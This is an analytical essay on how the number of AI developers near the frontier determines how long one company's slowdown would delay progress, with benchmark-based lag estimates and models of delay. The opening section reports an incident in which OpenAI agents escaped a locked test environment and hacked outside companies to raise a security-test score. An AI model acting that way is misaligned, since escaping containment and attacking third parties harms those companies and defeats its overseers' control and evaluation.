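# How the number of AI developers near the frontier changes the effect of slowing one of them

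## What is being asked when one AI developer slows down

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their models answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the companies release stronger ones every few months. Many people inside and outside these companies think AI progress is now too fast to manage safely, and some of them want a particular company to slow down. The effect of one company slowing down would depend largely on how many others are close behind it.

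Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) lists three main ingredients of better AI performance: training data, computation and improved algorithms. To train a new model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network on many thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the network's internal numbers until it predicts the data well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and use tools. Training runs are part of a larger body of work, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). A company can slow down any part of this, for example by buying fewer chips or by waiting longer between training runs.

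Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for two reasons. AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and he thought progress had become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. He also cited an incident that OpenAI disclosed that July, in which its AI agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a better score on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training. A law or a sudden shortage of chips or electricity can also slow a developer.

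Delaying a model's release doesn't necessarily slow development. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. Anthropic's staff were using a preview of Mythos before the public knew what it could do. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on the research teams, the median respondent estimated that the preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. The company's research may well have gone faster while customers waited.

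### The frontier, the lag and the two effects

The frontier is the highest level of general AI capability that any developer has reached at a given date. The released frontier includes only models that customers can use, while the internal frontier also includes models that developers keep to themselves. The released frontier can be months behind the internal one, so it matters which definition is used, as the Mythos case shows.

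A developer's lag is the number of months since the frontier was at the level of that developer's best current model. A near-frontier developer is one whose lag is at most a stated number of months. The number has to be stated because far fewer developers may be within three months of the frontier than within twelve.

A lag of a few months means a large difference in capability. Anthropic, citing the evaluation group METR, noted that by mid-2026 the length of software task that AI models can reliably complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, a developer three months behind the leader has a model that can complete tasks about 60% as long. Lag also grows slowly as a developer's resources shrink. The researcher Carl Shulman estimated that a developer with a sixteenth of the resources of the rest would become as dangerous as the rest already are within one to two years, if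 effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows at least fourfold a year.

Slowing one developer can have two effects. The pace effect is how many months the slowdown delays progress at the frontier. The leadership effect is whatever changes because a different developer takes the lead, such as weaker safeguards or a different government having authority over the leading company.

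Suppose developer A has the best model, B lags by three months and C by eight. If nothing interferes, A will reach some new capability in January, B in April and C in September. Now suppose A stops all development for a year while B and C carry on as before. B reaches the capability first, in April. The pace effect is three months, a quarter of the length of A's pause, and there is also a leadership effect. If A stopped for only two months, it would reach the capability in March, still ahead of B, so the pace effect would be two months and the leader would not change. If B did not exist, the year-long pause would delay the capability by eight months, until C reached it in September.

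Whether three months is a lot depends on what people would do with them. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two to make models behave as intended, before they reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Shulman thought that even three, six or twelve months could be worth having. A's sacrifice achieves little by Amodei's standard, but it may still make a useful difference by Shulman's.

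### "Others would do it anyway"

Nicholas Felstead (2026) wrote in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, a June article on the legal site Lawfare, that a single company that paused its frontier development "would accomplish little". He cited Anthropic, which had written earlier that month that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing wider public deliberation. Anthropic also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it simply "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically". The company said it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

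Anthropic's wording is more careful than the usual summary of it. Anthropic said that a lone pause accomplishes "much less" than a coordinated one, but that one lab could start it immediately. It predicted that a lone pause would affect who leads, but did not estimate how long it would delay AI development overall.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, said in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin that too many developers don't want to slow down. If Anthropic announced that it was slowing, he expected the others to think "This is awesome!" and to recruit more easily. Even if everyone who shares his view of the danger stayed away from AI companies altogether, he expected only a slight slowing, most of which would come from having fewer talented people working on capabilities. Karnofsky is not neutral, since his wife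 is Anthropic's president and co-founder and the family has a large financial stake in the company. But his claim about how rivals would behave is specific enough to test against evidence.

This claim is often made alongside a related one about how slowing down would harm the company itself. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. They acknowledged that no lab could ease off alone because of "intense competitive pressure", as Axios reported. But the harm to a company doesn't determine how much its pause would delay the frontier. A pause could ruin the company and still delay the frontier by half a year, or do the company almost no harm and cause no delay.

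The most famous failed appeal for a pause came in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all labs to pause training for six months. None did. Felstead thinks that no lab could be confident the others would follow. Amodei objects to a pause at that time, arguing that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of later ones. Both accounts bear on why a company might have declined to pause, but what would have happened if one had paused is unknown.

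### "We must stay in front"

The second familiar claim is that a careful company does more good at the frontier than behind it. Karnofsky (2022) describes the underlying dilemma in *Racing through a minefield*: a developer that moves too fast may cause a catastrophe, but one that moves too slowly may leave a less cautious developer to cause one.

In 2023, Anthropic explained its founding mainly in terms of research. It argued that many of the most serious safety problems might appear only in models near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so a lab that fell far behind could not do the safety research that mattered most. Anthropic also acknowledged that safety-motivated research might itself hasten dangerous technology.

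By November 2026 the emphasis had moved to influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top", in which other companies copy a responsible company's practices because recruits and customers reward those practices. He tells new employees to let the firms they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those firms then take much more interest in it. He writes that this works better for a company in the lead, though a footnote says it still works to some extent for one that is not, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He denies that the idea means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but insists that authoritarian states must not get there first.

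"Staying in front" covers at least two aims. One is to hold a lead, so that the careful company reaches dangerous capabilities first and has time to prepare before anyone else reaches them. The other is to remain among the leading companies, close enough to study the strongest models and to have practices that others want to copy. Only the first requires a gap between the company and its rivals. Both aims share the difficulty that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors, as Felstead observed, and so conclude that it should keep going, even though these beliefs cannot all be true.

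### The same number behind both claims

In the example above, A led B by three months, so A could delay the frontier by at most three months by stopping alone. In general, if rivals carry on unaffected, a leader that stops can delay the frontier by no more than its lead over the next developer, because by then that developer will have caught up.

If five developers are within three weeks of A and A stops, the frontier moves on within three weeks, and "others would do it anyway" is close to the truth. But A's lead is also at most three weeks, which leaves little time to use it before others have the same capability. If A's only rival is instead ten months behind, A has a lead worth protecting, and it could also delay the frontier by most of a year by stopping. With more close rivals, the effect of A stopping also depends less on how any one of them fares, since a failed training run at one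 company matters less when four others are about to finish theirs.

Someone who says that a company's slowdown would achieve nothing because many rivals are close cannot consistently say that the company's lead gives the world time to prepare, since a lead does that only when few rivals are close. The same reasoning applies to critics of the leading companies. If a pause by the leader would gain a year, then the leader is a year ahead, and a critic who calls that lead worthless needs some other reason, such as distrust of the people who would use it.

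Several positions are consistent. One is that there are many rivals, that slowing one company changes little, and that a careful company should stay near the frontier to do research and set an example. Karnofsky's interview comes close to this. Another is that even a three-week lead is valuable, on the assumption that the danger is determined only by how careful the first developer to reach a critical capability is. The argument then depends mostly on that assumption, which needs its own defence.

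Karnofsky (2023), in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, made two relevant claims within a few paragraphs. He argued that a careful lab could keep its effect on the speed of AI small by releasing nothing more advanced than other labs had released. He also argued that a lead of several months could allow a huge amount of automated safety research. He presented these as separate scenarios, a modest success and a big one, so they don't contradict each other. But it would be a mistake to expect both the small effect on speed and the huge amount of safety research from the same lab, because if a lab leads by several months, its pause could delay the frontier by several months.

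### An early dispute over the count

A reader commenting on the playbook post objected that a careful lab at the frontier puts pressure on the leader, which speeds up research and encourages hasty releases. Karnofsky agreed that a careful lab would have this effect but thought it would be small in a field with "lots of players", where the leader would feel the pressure whatever any one company did.

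The commenter denied that there were many competitors, saying that almost nobody matched OpenAI and Anthropic in deployed capabilities and that Google had not been a serious competitor for seven months. The commenter argued that without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed longer with its existing models. The commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI three to five months closer, and expected the effect to compound as products that arrived earlier attracted money and talent.

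Karnofsky replied that it is a big leap to conclude that releasing a product some months early makes transformative AI arrive the same number of months early. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, companies that already had the money to work at nearly full speed would have continued their research. He added that he had worried much more in mid-2022 about a careful lab speeding up the field, but that the further harm seemed a lot smaller after ChatGPT came out.

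The commenter and Karnofsky were partly counting different things. The commenter counted companies at the released frontier, meaning those with comparable products on the market. Karnofsky's reply relied on companies that could keep developing AI, whether or not they had released anything. Neither offered measurements, and the figure of three to five months was a guess that its author called vague. Still, the commenter had found the weak point in the argument, which was the factual premise that there were "lots of players". Whether that was true could depend on the year, 2022 or 2023, or on whether one counted products or research.

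The number of AI developers near the frontier remains in dispute. In 2025 Wiblin spoke of "maybe five top players", while Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a 2026 newsletter, describes two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, as setting the pace. Asking one company to pause is a different proposal depending on whether it is one of two or one of five.

Estimating the effect of one slowdown therefore starts with counting the developers close to the frontier, converting that count into a delay in months, and correcting the delay for rivals that depend on the slowed company or react to it. The next steps are to weigh the delay against the change in which developer leads, consider several developers slowing together, and check the result against past slowdowns.

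## Counting the developers close to the frontier

Counting the developers near the frontier takes five steps: choosing a measure of capability, converting each developer's best score into months of lag, setting a cutoff, counting the developers inside it, and repeating the count with other cutoffs. The last step matters because, for a single day in June 2026, the same scores give a count of two with one cutoff and nine with another. Nearly all public measurements cover only released models, because outsiders can't test unreleased ones.

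### Choosing a measure of capability

AI researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, and one hard enough for the latest models is usually too hard for older ones. So no single benchmark can compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model well.

The research organisation Epoch AI deals with this by combining many benchmarks (37 in early 2026) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. The statistical method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, and each benchmark also has a slope a, which is high if the test separates weaker from stronger models sharply. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

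expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a much more capable one should score close to 100%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

Researchers can compare two models that haven't taken the same tests. Suppose model X gets 90% on an old benchmark and 20% on a new one, while model Y has taken only the new one and gets 50%. Y outscored X on the new benchmark, which X's results show is much harder, so Y is the stronger model and would probably do very well on the old one. Researchers can use chains of such overlaps to compare models from different years. The method assumes nothing about how capability grows with time or computing power, so they can also use it to measure the speed of progress.

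Before fitting the scores, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice results so that random guessing counts as zero. The index's units are arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and Epoch AI treats a ten-point rise as the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. When the index began, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of software tasks that models could complete.

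The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, which averages a smaller set of tests that are hard for current models. The company sometimes replaces some of the tests, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in July 2026 and 50 on the version introduced in September. The company's Progress Index places models released years apart on one scale, using a method related to the ECI's.

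Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, ranks models by Elo rating, a system from chess. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found six companies in Arena's top tier in March 2026. Anthropic led with 1,503 points. xAI was eight points behind it, Google nine, OpenAI 22, Alibaba 54 and DeepSeek 79. Under the Elo formula, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that voters prefer its model about 53% of the time. Its 79-point lead over DeepSeek raises that to about 61%.

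By that measure six developers were nearly level. But xAI was only eight points behind the leader on Arena in March and about ten months behind on the ECI in June. Both models can probably answer many Arena questions well, in which case the votes partly reflect style. People who want a slowdown mostly worry about AI doing difficult work such as automated research or hacking, and benchmarks with difficult tasks are a better guide to those abilities.

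### Converting scores into months

One of the two common ways to turn an ECI score into a date is to use a trend line. Since April 2024 the best models have gained about 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, so a developer's lag in months is the gap between its score and the trend line's current value, divided by 1.25. For example, a score of 137.5 matches the trend line's value in February 2025. At this rate five points take four months, which agrees with the four-month doubling time for software tasks that Anthropic cited.

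The other way to measure a developer's lag is to find the first day when any released model scored at least as high as its best model. In mid-June 2026, Google DeepMind's best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an ECI score of 155.07. In Epoch AI's data, the frontier passed that level on 5 February, when OpenAI and Anthropic both released models scoring above 155.5. That puts Google 131 days, or 4.3 months, behind as of 16 June. The trend-line method would give a lag of only about two months, because the line, extended to June, is at about 157.5. The actual leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.29. When the leader is well above the trend, looking back gives a better estimate of how far behind the others are.

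Looking back has its own weakness, because a tiny shortfall in score can add weeks to a developer's measured lag. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, scored 161.00, 0.29 points less than GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, so Anthropic's lag on 16 June was 54 days. Yet the uncertainty ranges of the two scores almost coincide, so either model could be the stronger.

To account for uncertainty in benchmark scores, Epoch AI draws many random samples from its benchmark results and recalculates every model's score for each one. It counts a model as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of the samples. This test is generous to the follower. In Epoch's comparison of open-weight with closed models, it gives an average lag of four months, compared with six months when the follower's best-estimate score must be higher than the leader's.

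### Published measurements of lag

Developers of open-weight models publish the models' internal numbers, so anyone can download and run them. Most of the strongest come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Epoch's figure of four months covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the frontier was not significantly better. The average gap was 8 ECI points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Dividing 8 by the trend of 1.25 points a month gives 6.4 months, which is closer to the result of the stricter test. For that period, about six months is the better estimate of how long rivals take to fully match the leader.

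Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged the frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. American companies developed every frontier model in that period. Over nearly the same period, Epoch found that open-weight models lagged by an average of only three months. The open-weight group overlaps with the Chinese one but also includes strong models that Meta, an American company, released in those years.

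Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, made the most recent measurement, using the Progress Index. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Its lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because a developer falls another day behind each day until it releases a better model.

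Lags in particular skills can differ from the general lag. On a version of the ECI for cyber skills, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind closed models, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. In summer 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a cyber lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI describes this lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

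One strong model can account for much of the apparent gap between the leading developer and a follower. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on the cyber index. A follower exactly on the trend would have appeared about seven months behind without having slowed down.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reached a similar figure with a different method, using METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that models can complete. It estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, and that the length of tasks closed models could complete doubled every 5.5 months. Closed models could then handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models could. With the faster doubling time of four months, the same lag would mean tasks more than twice as long.

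### The lag of each developer

The table below gives lags in months. The column for 2024 to early 2026 shows each developer's smallest and largest lag on the ECI by the trend-line method. A minus sign means the developer's model was above the trend. The June column shows lags on the ECI measured back from 16 June 2026. A question mark means the estimate depends on old or indirect evidence.

| Developer | Range, 2024 to early 2026 | 16 June 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
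|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 to 5.7 | 0 | about 1 or less |
| Anthropic | 1.2 to 7.1 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 to 7.2 | 4.3 | about 1 or less |
| Meta | 5.0 to 19.5 | 6.1 | 2 to 6? |
| Alibaba | 3.3 to 10.0 | 6.9 | 6 to 12? |
| Moonshot | no figure | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| Z.ai | no figure | 6.9 | 6 to 12? |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 1.0 to 11.5 | 10.3 | 6 or more? |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 to 11.9 | 10.3 | 6 to 16? |
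| Amazon | no figure | no figure | 5.8 |

Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have the same lag in June because the frontier passed all three scores on one day, 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Similarly, GPT-5 had passed the scores of DeepSeek and xAI in August 2025. Such jumps make the developers look more alike in lag than in score.

The December column combines several sources. Raschka's figures cover Anthropic, Moonshot and Amazon. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, released on 28 October, took first place on the Intelligence Index, according to LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which republishes Artificial Analysis' scores. Google then released the slightly stronger Gemini 4 Neon, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered the index in second place on 17 November. So both companies' best models were at a level that no model had reached before 28 October, about five weeks before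 Raschka's measurement.

Meta's position is less clear. Its Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 in September, below the 50 of Claude Fable 5, a June model. That would put Meta almost six months behind by December. But its newer Muse Wonder Full came within nine Elo points of Claude Opus 5.5, a September model, on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which ranks models on professional knowledge work. If that result holds for other kinds of work, Meta is two or three months behind.

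The figure for SpaceXAI assumes that Grok 4.5, released in July, is still its best model. Grok 4.5 scored slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.8, which came out on 28 May, 189 days before 3 December. In September, Z.ai ranked below SpaceXAI, and Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models scored lower still. A new release by any of these four developers could shorten that developer's lag by months.

A developer that has fallen far behind can catch up suddenly, as Meta did. In February 2026 it was 19.5 months behind on the trend-line measure, further than any other large American developer. In April it released Muse Spark, which matched the level the frontier had reached in December, 3.9 months earlier. By September Meta ranked third among all developers on the Artificial Analysis (2026) index. A count that excluded Meta in February for being so far behind would have been wrong within two months. Mistral,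 a French developer, was 17.8 months behind at about the same time, and leaving it out of the table may prove to be a similar mistake.

### Setting the cutoff and counting

The cutoff for counting a developer as close to the frontier should match the length of the slowdown, because only rivals that catch up before the leader starts again can overtake it. If the others continue at the same speed, this means counting developers within three months of the leader for a three-month pause and within a year for a year-long one.

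The next table shows how many developers, including the leader, fall within each of four cutoffs. A question mark next to a name means the evidence for including that developer is inconclusive.

| Cutoff | 16 June 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2: OpenAI, Anthropic | 3: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| 4 months | 2: the same | 4 or 5: also Moonshot, Meta? |
| 6 months | 3: also Google DeepMind | 6 to 8: also Meta, Amazon, SpaceXAI?, Z.ai? |
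| 12 months | 9: also Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek | 8 to 10: also SpaceXAI, Z.ai, Alibaba?, DeepSeek? |

The June count is very sensitive to the cutoff. Only three developers were within six months, but four more were between 6.1 and 6.9 months behind, so a cutoff of seven months gives seven developers. The December count rises more steadily as the cutoff lengthens, and it is higher at the short cutoffs, which matter most for brief slowdowns. In June, the field was a two-company race over the following four months or so, but a crowded one over the following year.

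Counting by score gives yet another answer. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported on 17 July that six developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, SpaceXAI, Z.ai and Meta) had a model above 50 on the company's Intelligence Index, up from two in early June. Google was missing, although it ranked third on the ECI a month earlier. The threshold was also nine or ten points below the leader's score of 60, and a gap in points doesn't convert to a fixed number of months. Even so, the count rose quickly, with four of the six developers joining in six weeks.

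The same figures show how much a lag depends on the index. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 on its launch on 16 July, higher than every model released before Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 had been released 37 days earlier, so that was Moonshot's lag. Raschka, using the Progress Index and the date on which the weights became public, puts Kimi K3 95 days behind. A two-month cutoff would therefore exclude Moonshot from the count if Raschka's method were used, but not the first.

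### Weighting developers by size

A plain count treats a developer with a tenth of the leader's resources as the leader's equal. One way to correct for this is to calculate an effective number of developers. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the developers' shares of some resource, adding up to 1, the effective number is

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

The effective number of developers is one divided by the sum of their squared shares. Five developers with equal shares have an effective number of five. If one has 80% and the other four have 5% each, the effective number is about 1.5. Economists use the same sum, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure market concentration.

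Computing power is a sensible basis for calculating the developers' shares. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers had at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 0.284 | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 0.258 | 0.067 |
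| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.194 | 0.038 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 0.163 | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 1 | 0.222 |

The effective number is 1 / 0.222, or 4.5. The five developers are close enough in size that weighting makes little difference. Adding a sixth with a tenth of OpenAI's computing power would raise the plain count by 1 but the effective number by only about 0.25.

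The estimates are rough, particularly for Google DeepMind, whose 90% confidence interval runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million. The effective number falls to 4.1 at the top of that range and stays at 4.5 at the bottom. The shares have also changed since. Epoch reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI, and SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. OpenAI used only about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training, and the rest to serve customers. Shares of research computing would therefore be a better measure, but Epoch's figures don't include them for all five companies.

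A more serious problem is that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) does not yet cover Chinese developers. Moonshot would probably have a small share, yet it was closer to the frontier in December than companies with far more chips. Epoch's rough estimates suggest that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out about six months later and scored only 1.6 ECI points lower. Weighting developers by computing power therefore helps show which ones have enough of it to push the frontier forward, but it gives too little weight to those that follow with much less.

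### How a count goes wrong

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, object to measuring all models on one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark belongs to the period in which it was designed. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and test each era's models on benchmarks from that era. In their account, a leading company opens each era with a new kind of model and jumps ahead. The others then work out what it did and catch up, partly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In each era, open models took about half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model.

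If this is right, an average lag is a poor guide to the lag at any given moment. A developer has a large lead if it stops just after opening a new era, and almost none if it stops near the end of one. The ECI only partly meets the objection. Its difficulty estimates account for old benchmarks being easier, but the index still combines skill at school mathematics problems and skill at running a long software project into a single score, as if they were amounts of the same thing. It may also underrate Anthropic, whose models have a somewhat different pattern of strengths from other companies'.

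Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on benchmarks with private questions, so their real lag is probably longer than the measured one. Kimi K3 is an exception, having come second only to Claude Fable 5 on a private Artificial Analysis test of long office tasks. The measured lag can also be too long. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a threshold is often one that got a lucky result. Benchmark organisations usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to be lucky.

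Released models are an imperfect stand-in for internal ones. Suppose the leader keeps its models private for a period H and the follower keeps its own private for h. Then

internal lag = released lag + H − h

The lag between two developers' public releases matches the lag between their internal models if both hold their models back equally long. If the leader holds a model back for four months, as Amodei said Anthropic did with Mythos, and the follower for one, then a released lag of three months means an internal lag of six. A follower may also wait longer than the leader, which makes the released lag longer than the internal one. Outsiders rarely know how long either developer waited. The internal lag is the relevant one for a slowdown of development, so a count based on public scores could include rivals that are several months too far behind.

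Even an accurate lag only measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, whereas someone considering a pause wants to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, which came out in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, which matched it 4.3 months later. That gap could describe either the start or the end of the period. The choice doesn't matter if leader and follower improve at the same speed. But Mozilla estimated that the length of tasks open models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, a backward-looking lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, which the open models would make up in about 3.1 months if the closed ones stood still.

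The leading developer also changes often. On 4 September 2026 Google ranked seventh among developers on the Artificial Analysis index, behind the leader, three American rivals and two Chinese ones. On 28 October, 54 days later, it released the model that took first place. Within weeks Anthropic was ahead again on the Progress Index. A list of near-frontier developers made in early September would have ranked Google low, and anyone predicting who would overtake a paused leader would probably have named another developer.

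Epoch found that GPT-4 stayed at the top of the ECI for roughly a year after March 2023. No model since has led for much more than three months. The commenter who told Karnofsky in 2023 that there weren't "lots of players" was therefore closer to the truth about released models at that time. "Lots of players" describes late 2026 much better, though only about three developers were within two months of the leader. Because one release can move a developer from seventh to first, a useful count covers several dates across a full round of releases and reports the range.

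## Calculating how long one slowdown delays the frontier

Calculating the delay in months from the number of developers requires an assumption about how AI progress happens. Two simple models cover most of the possibilities. In the steady model, every developer advances at a predictable speed, so the leader reaches each new capability first unless it slows down. In the random model, any developer can make the next breakthrough at any time. The calculations below assume that the other developers don't depend on the slowed one or react to it.

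### If progress is steady

The earlier example of developers A, B and C used the steady model. More generally, suppose A leads B by L months, both advance at the same speed, and A loses d months of progress. A then reaches each later capability d months after it otherwise would have, while B reaches it L months after A's original date. The frontier gets there when the first of them does, so

delay = d or L, whichever is smaller

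A can also slow down without stopping. If A works at half speed for four months, it loses two months of progress, so d is 2. Developers further back than B do not affect the result. Slowing B does not delay the frontier, because A would have arrived first anyway, but it widens A's lead, so a later stop by A could delay the frontier for longer.

In mid-June 2026, OpenAI's best released model was 1.8 months ahead of Anthropic's, so by this calculation OpenAI could have delayed the released frontier by at most 1.8 months, however long it stopped. In early December, Anthropic led by about a month or less, so it could have delayed the frontier by no more than about a month. The limit was much higher when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, because GPT-4 remained the best released model for roughly a year. If released models were a fair guide to internal ones, a six-month pause by OpenAI alone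 would then have delayed the frontier by the full six months.

### How much progress a pause costs the developer

In the formula, d is the progress lost, which can be less than the length of the pause. *Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes two extremes. At one extreme, a company that pauses for some months may resume at its old speed and stay that many months behind its original schedule. At the other, it may catch up to where it would have been, because better chips and published research kept arriving while it waited. In that case the pause delays the frontier only temporarily, and the leader doesn't use up its lead. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between.

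A paused company is unlikely to catch up fully, because developers learn by repetition. A very large training run goes better for a company that did one a tenth as large a year earlier. Strong models also bring in revenue, investment and staff, and speed up research on their successors. A paused company misses some of each of these benefits.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) gives a worked example of partial catch-up. A company that spends half its computing power on research needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Its total computing power doubles every six months, whatever share goes to research. If the company halves that share, the time needed rises to 22.1 months rather than doubling to 36. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so research with half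 the computing power still goes 71% as fast, which alone would give about 25.5 months. The rest of the difference comes from the growth in computing power, because the slower company has more chips by the time it reaches each stage.

The same equations give the delay from a complete pause. If the company stops research for the first six months, it restarts with 41% more research capacity than it had and finishes only 2.4 months late, whereas a six-month pause just before the end makes it finish six months late. The inputs are illustrative, but an early pause causes less delay than a late one whenever chips keep arriving during the pause and the company can use them afterwards.

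### If breakthroughs come at random

The random model comes from the economics of patent races. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) describes identical firms that each pay for a research project with an uncertain completion date, where only the first to finish wins the reward. Each firm's waiting time follows an exponential distribution, so its chance of success in the coming month is the same however long it has been trying.

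Suppose each of N developers has a rate of success h, measured per month. The delay from stopping one of them for good follows in four steps:

1. If the developers' successes are independent, their rates add up, so the total rate is N × h. Five developers with a rate of 1/60 each have a total rate of 5/60.
2. The expected wait for the first success is one divided by the total rate. Call it W. In this example it is 60/5, or 12 months.
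3. With one developer gone, the total rate is (N − 1) × h, so the expected wait becomes W × N/(N − 1).
4. Subtracting the original wait leaves a delay of W/(N − 1).

The table gives the results for W = 12 months. The last column covers a 46-day pause and uses another formula, derived below.

| Equal developers | Expected wait after one stops for good | Delay from stopping for good | Delay from a 1.5-month pause |
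|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 months | 12 months | 22 days |
| 3 | 18 months | 6 months | 15 days |
| 5 | 15 months | 3 months | 9 days |
| 8 | 13.7 months | 1.7 months | 5 days |

These delays are averages over very different outcomes. In this model, with five equal developers, there is a four-in-five chance that one of the others would have been first. In that case "others would do it anyway" is correct, and stopping the fifth developer delays nothing. There is a one-in-five chance that the stopped developer would have been first, and the delay is then 15 months on average, the expected wait for one of the remaining four. A fifth of 15 months is the 3 months in the table.

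Developers are rarely equal. Let s be one developer's share of the total rate, which in Loury's model is also its chance of being first. Without it the total rate falls to (1 − s)/W, so

expected wait = W/(1 − s)

and the delay is W × s/(1 − s). The shares of computing power calculated earlier give a rough idea of the numbers. OpenAI had 28.4% of the five American companies' total at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI had 10%. If success rates were proportional to computing power and W were 12 months, stopping OpenAI for good would cost 4.8 months and stopping SpaceXAI 1.3. With Gan's diminishing returns, the shares become 24% and 14%, and the delays 3.8 and 2.0 months. All these figures are somewhat too high, because the shares leave out the Chinese developers.

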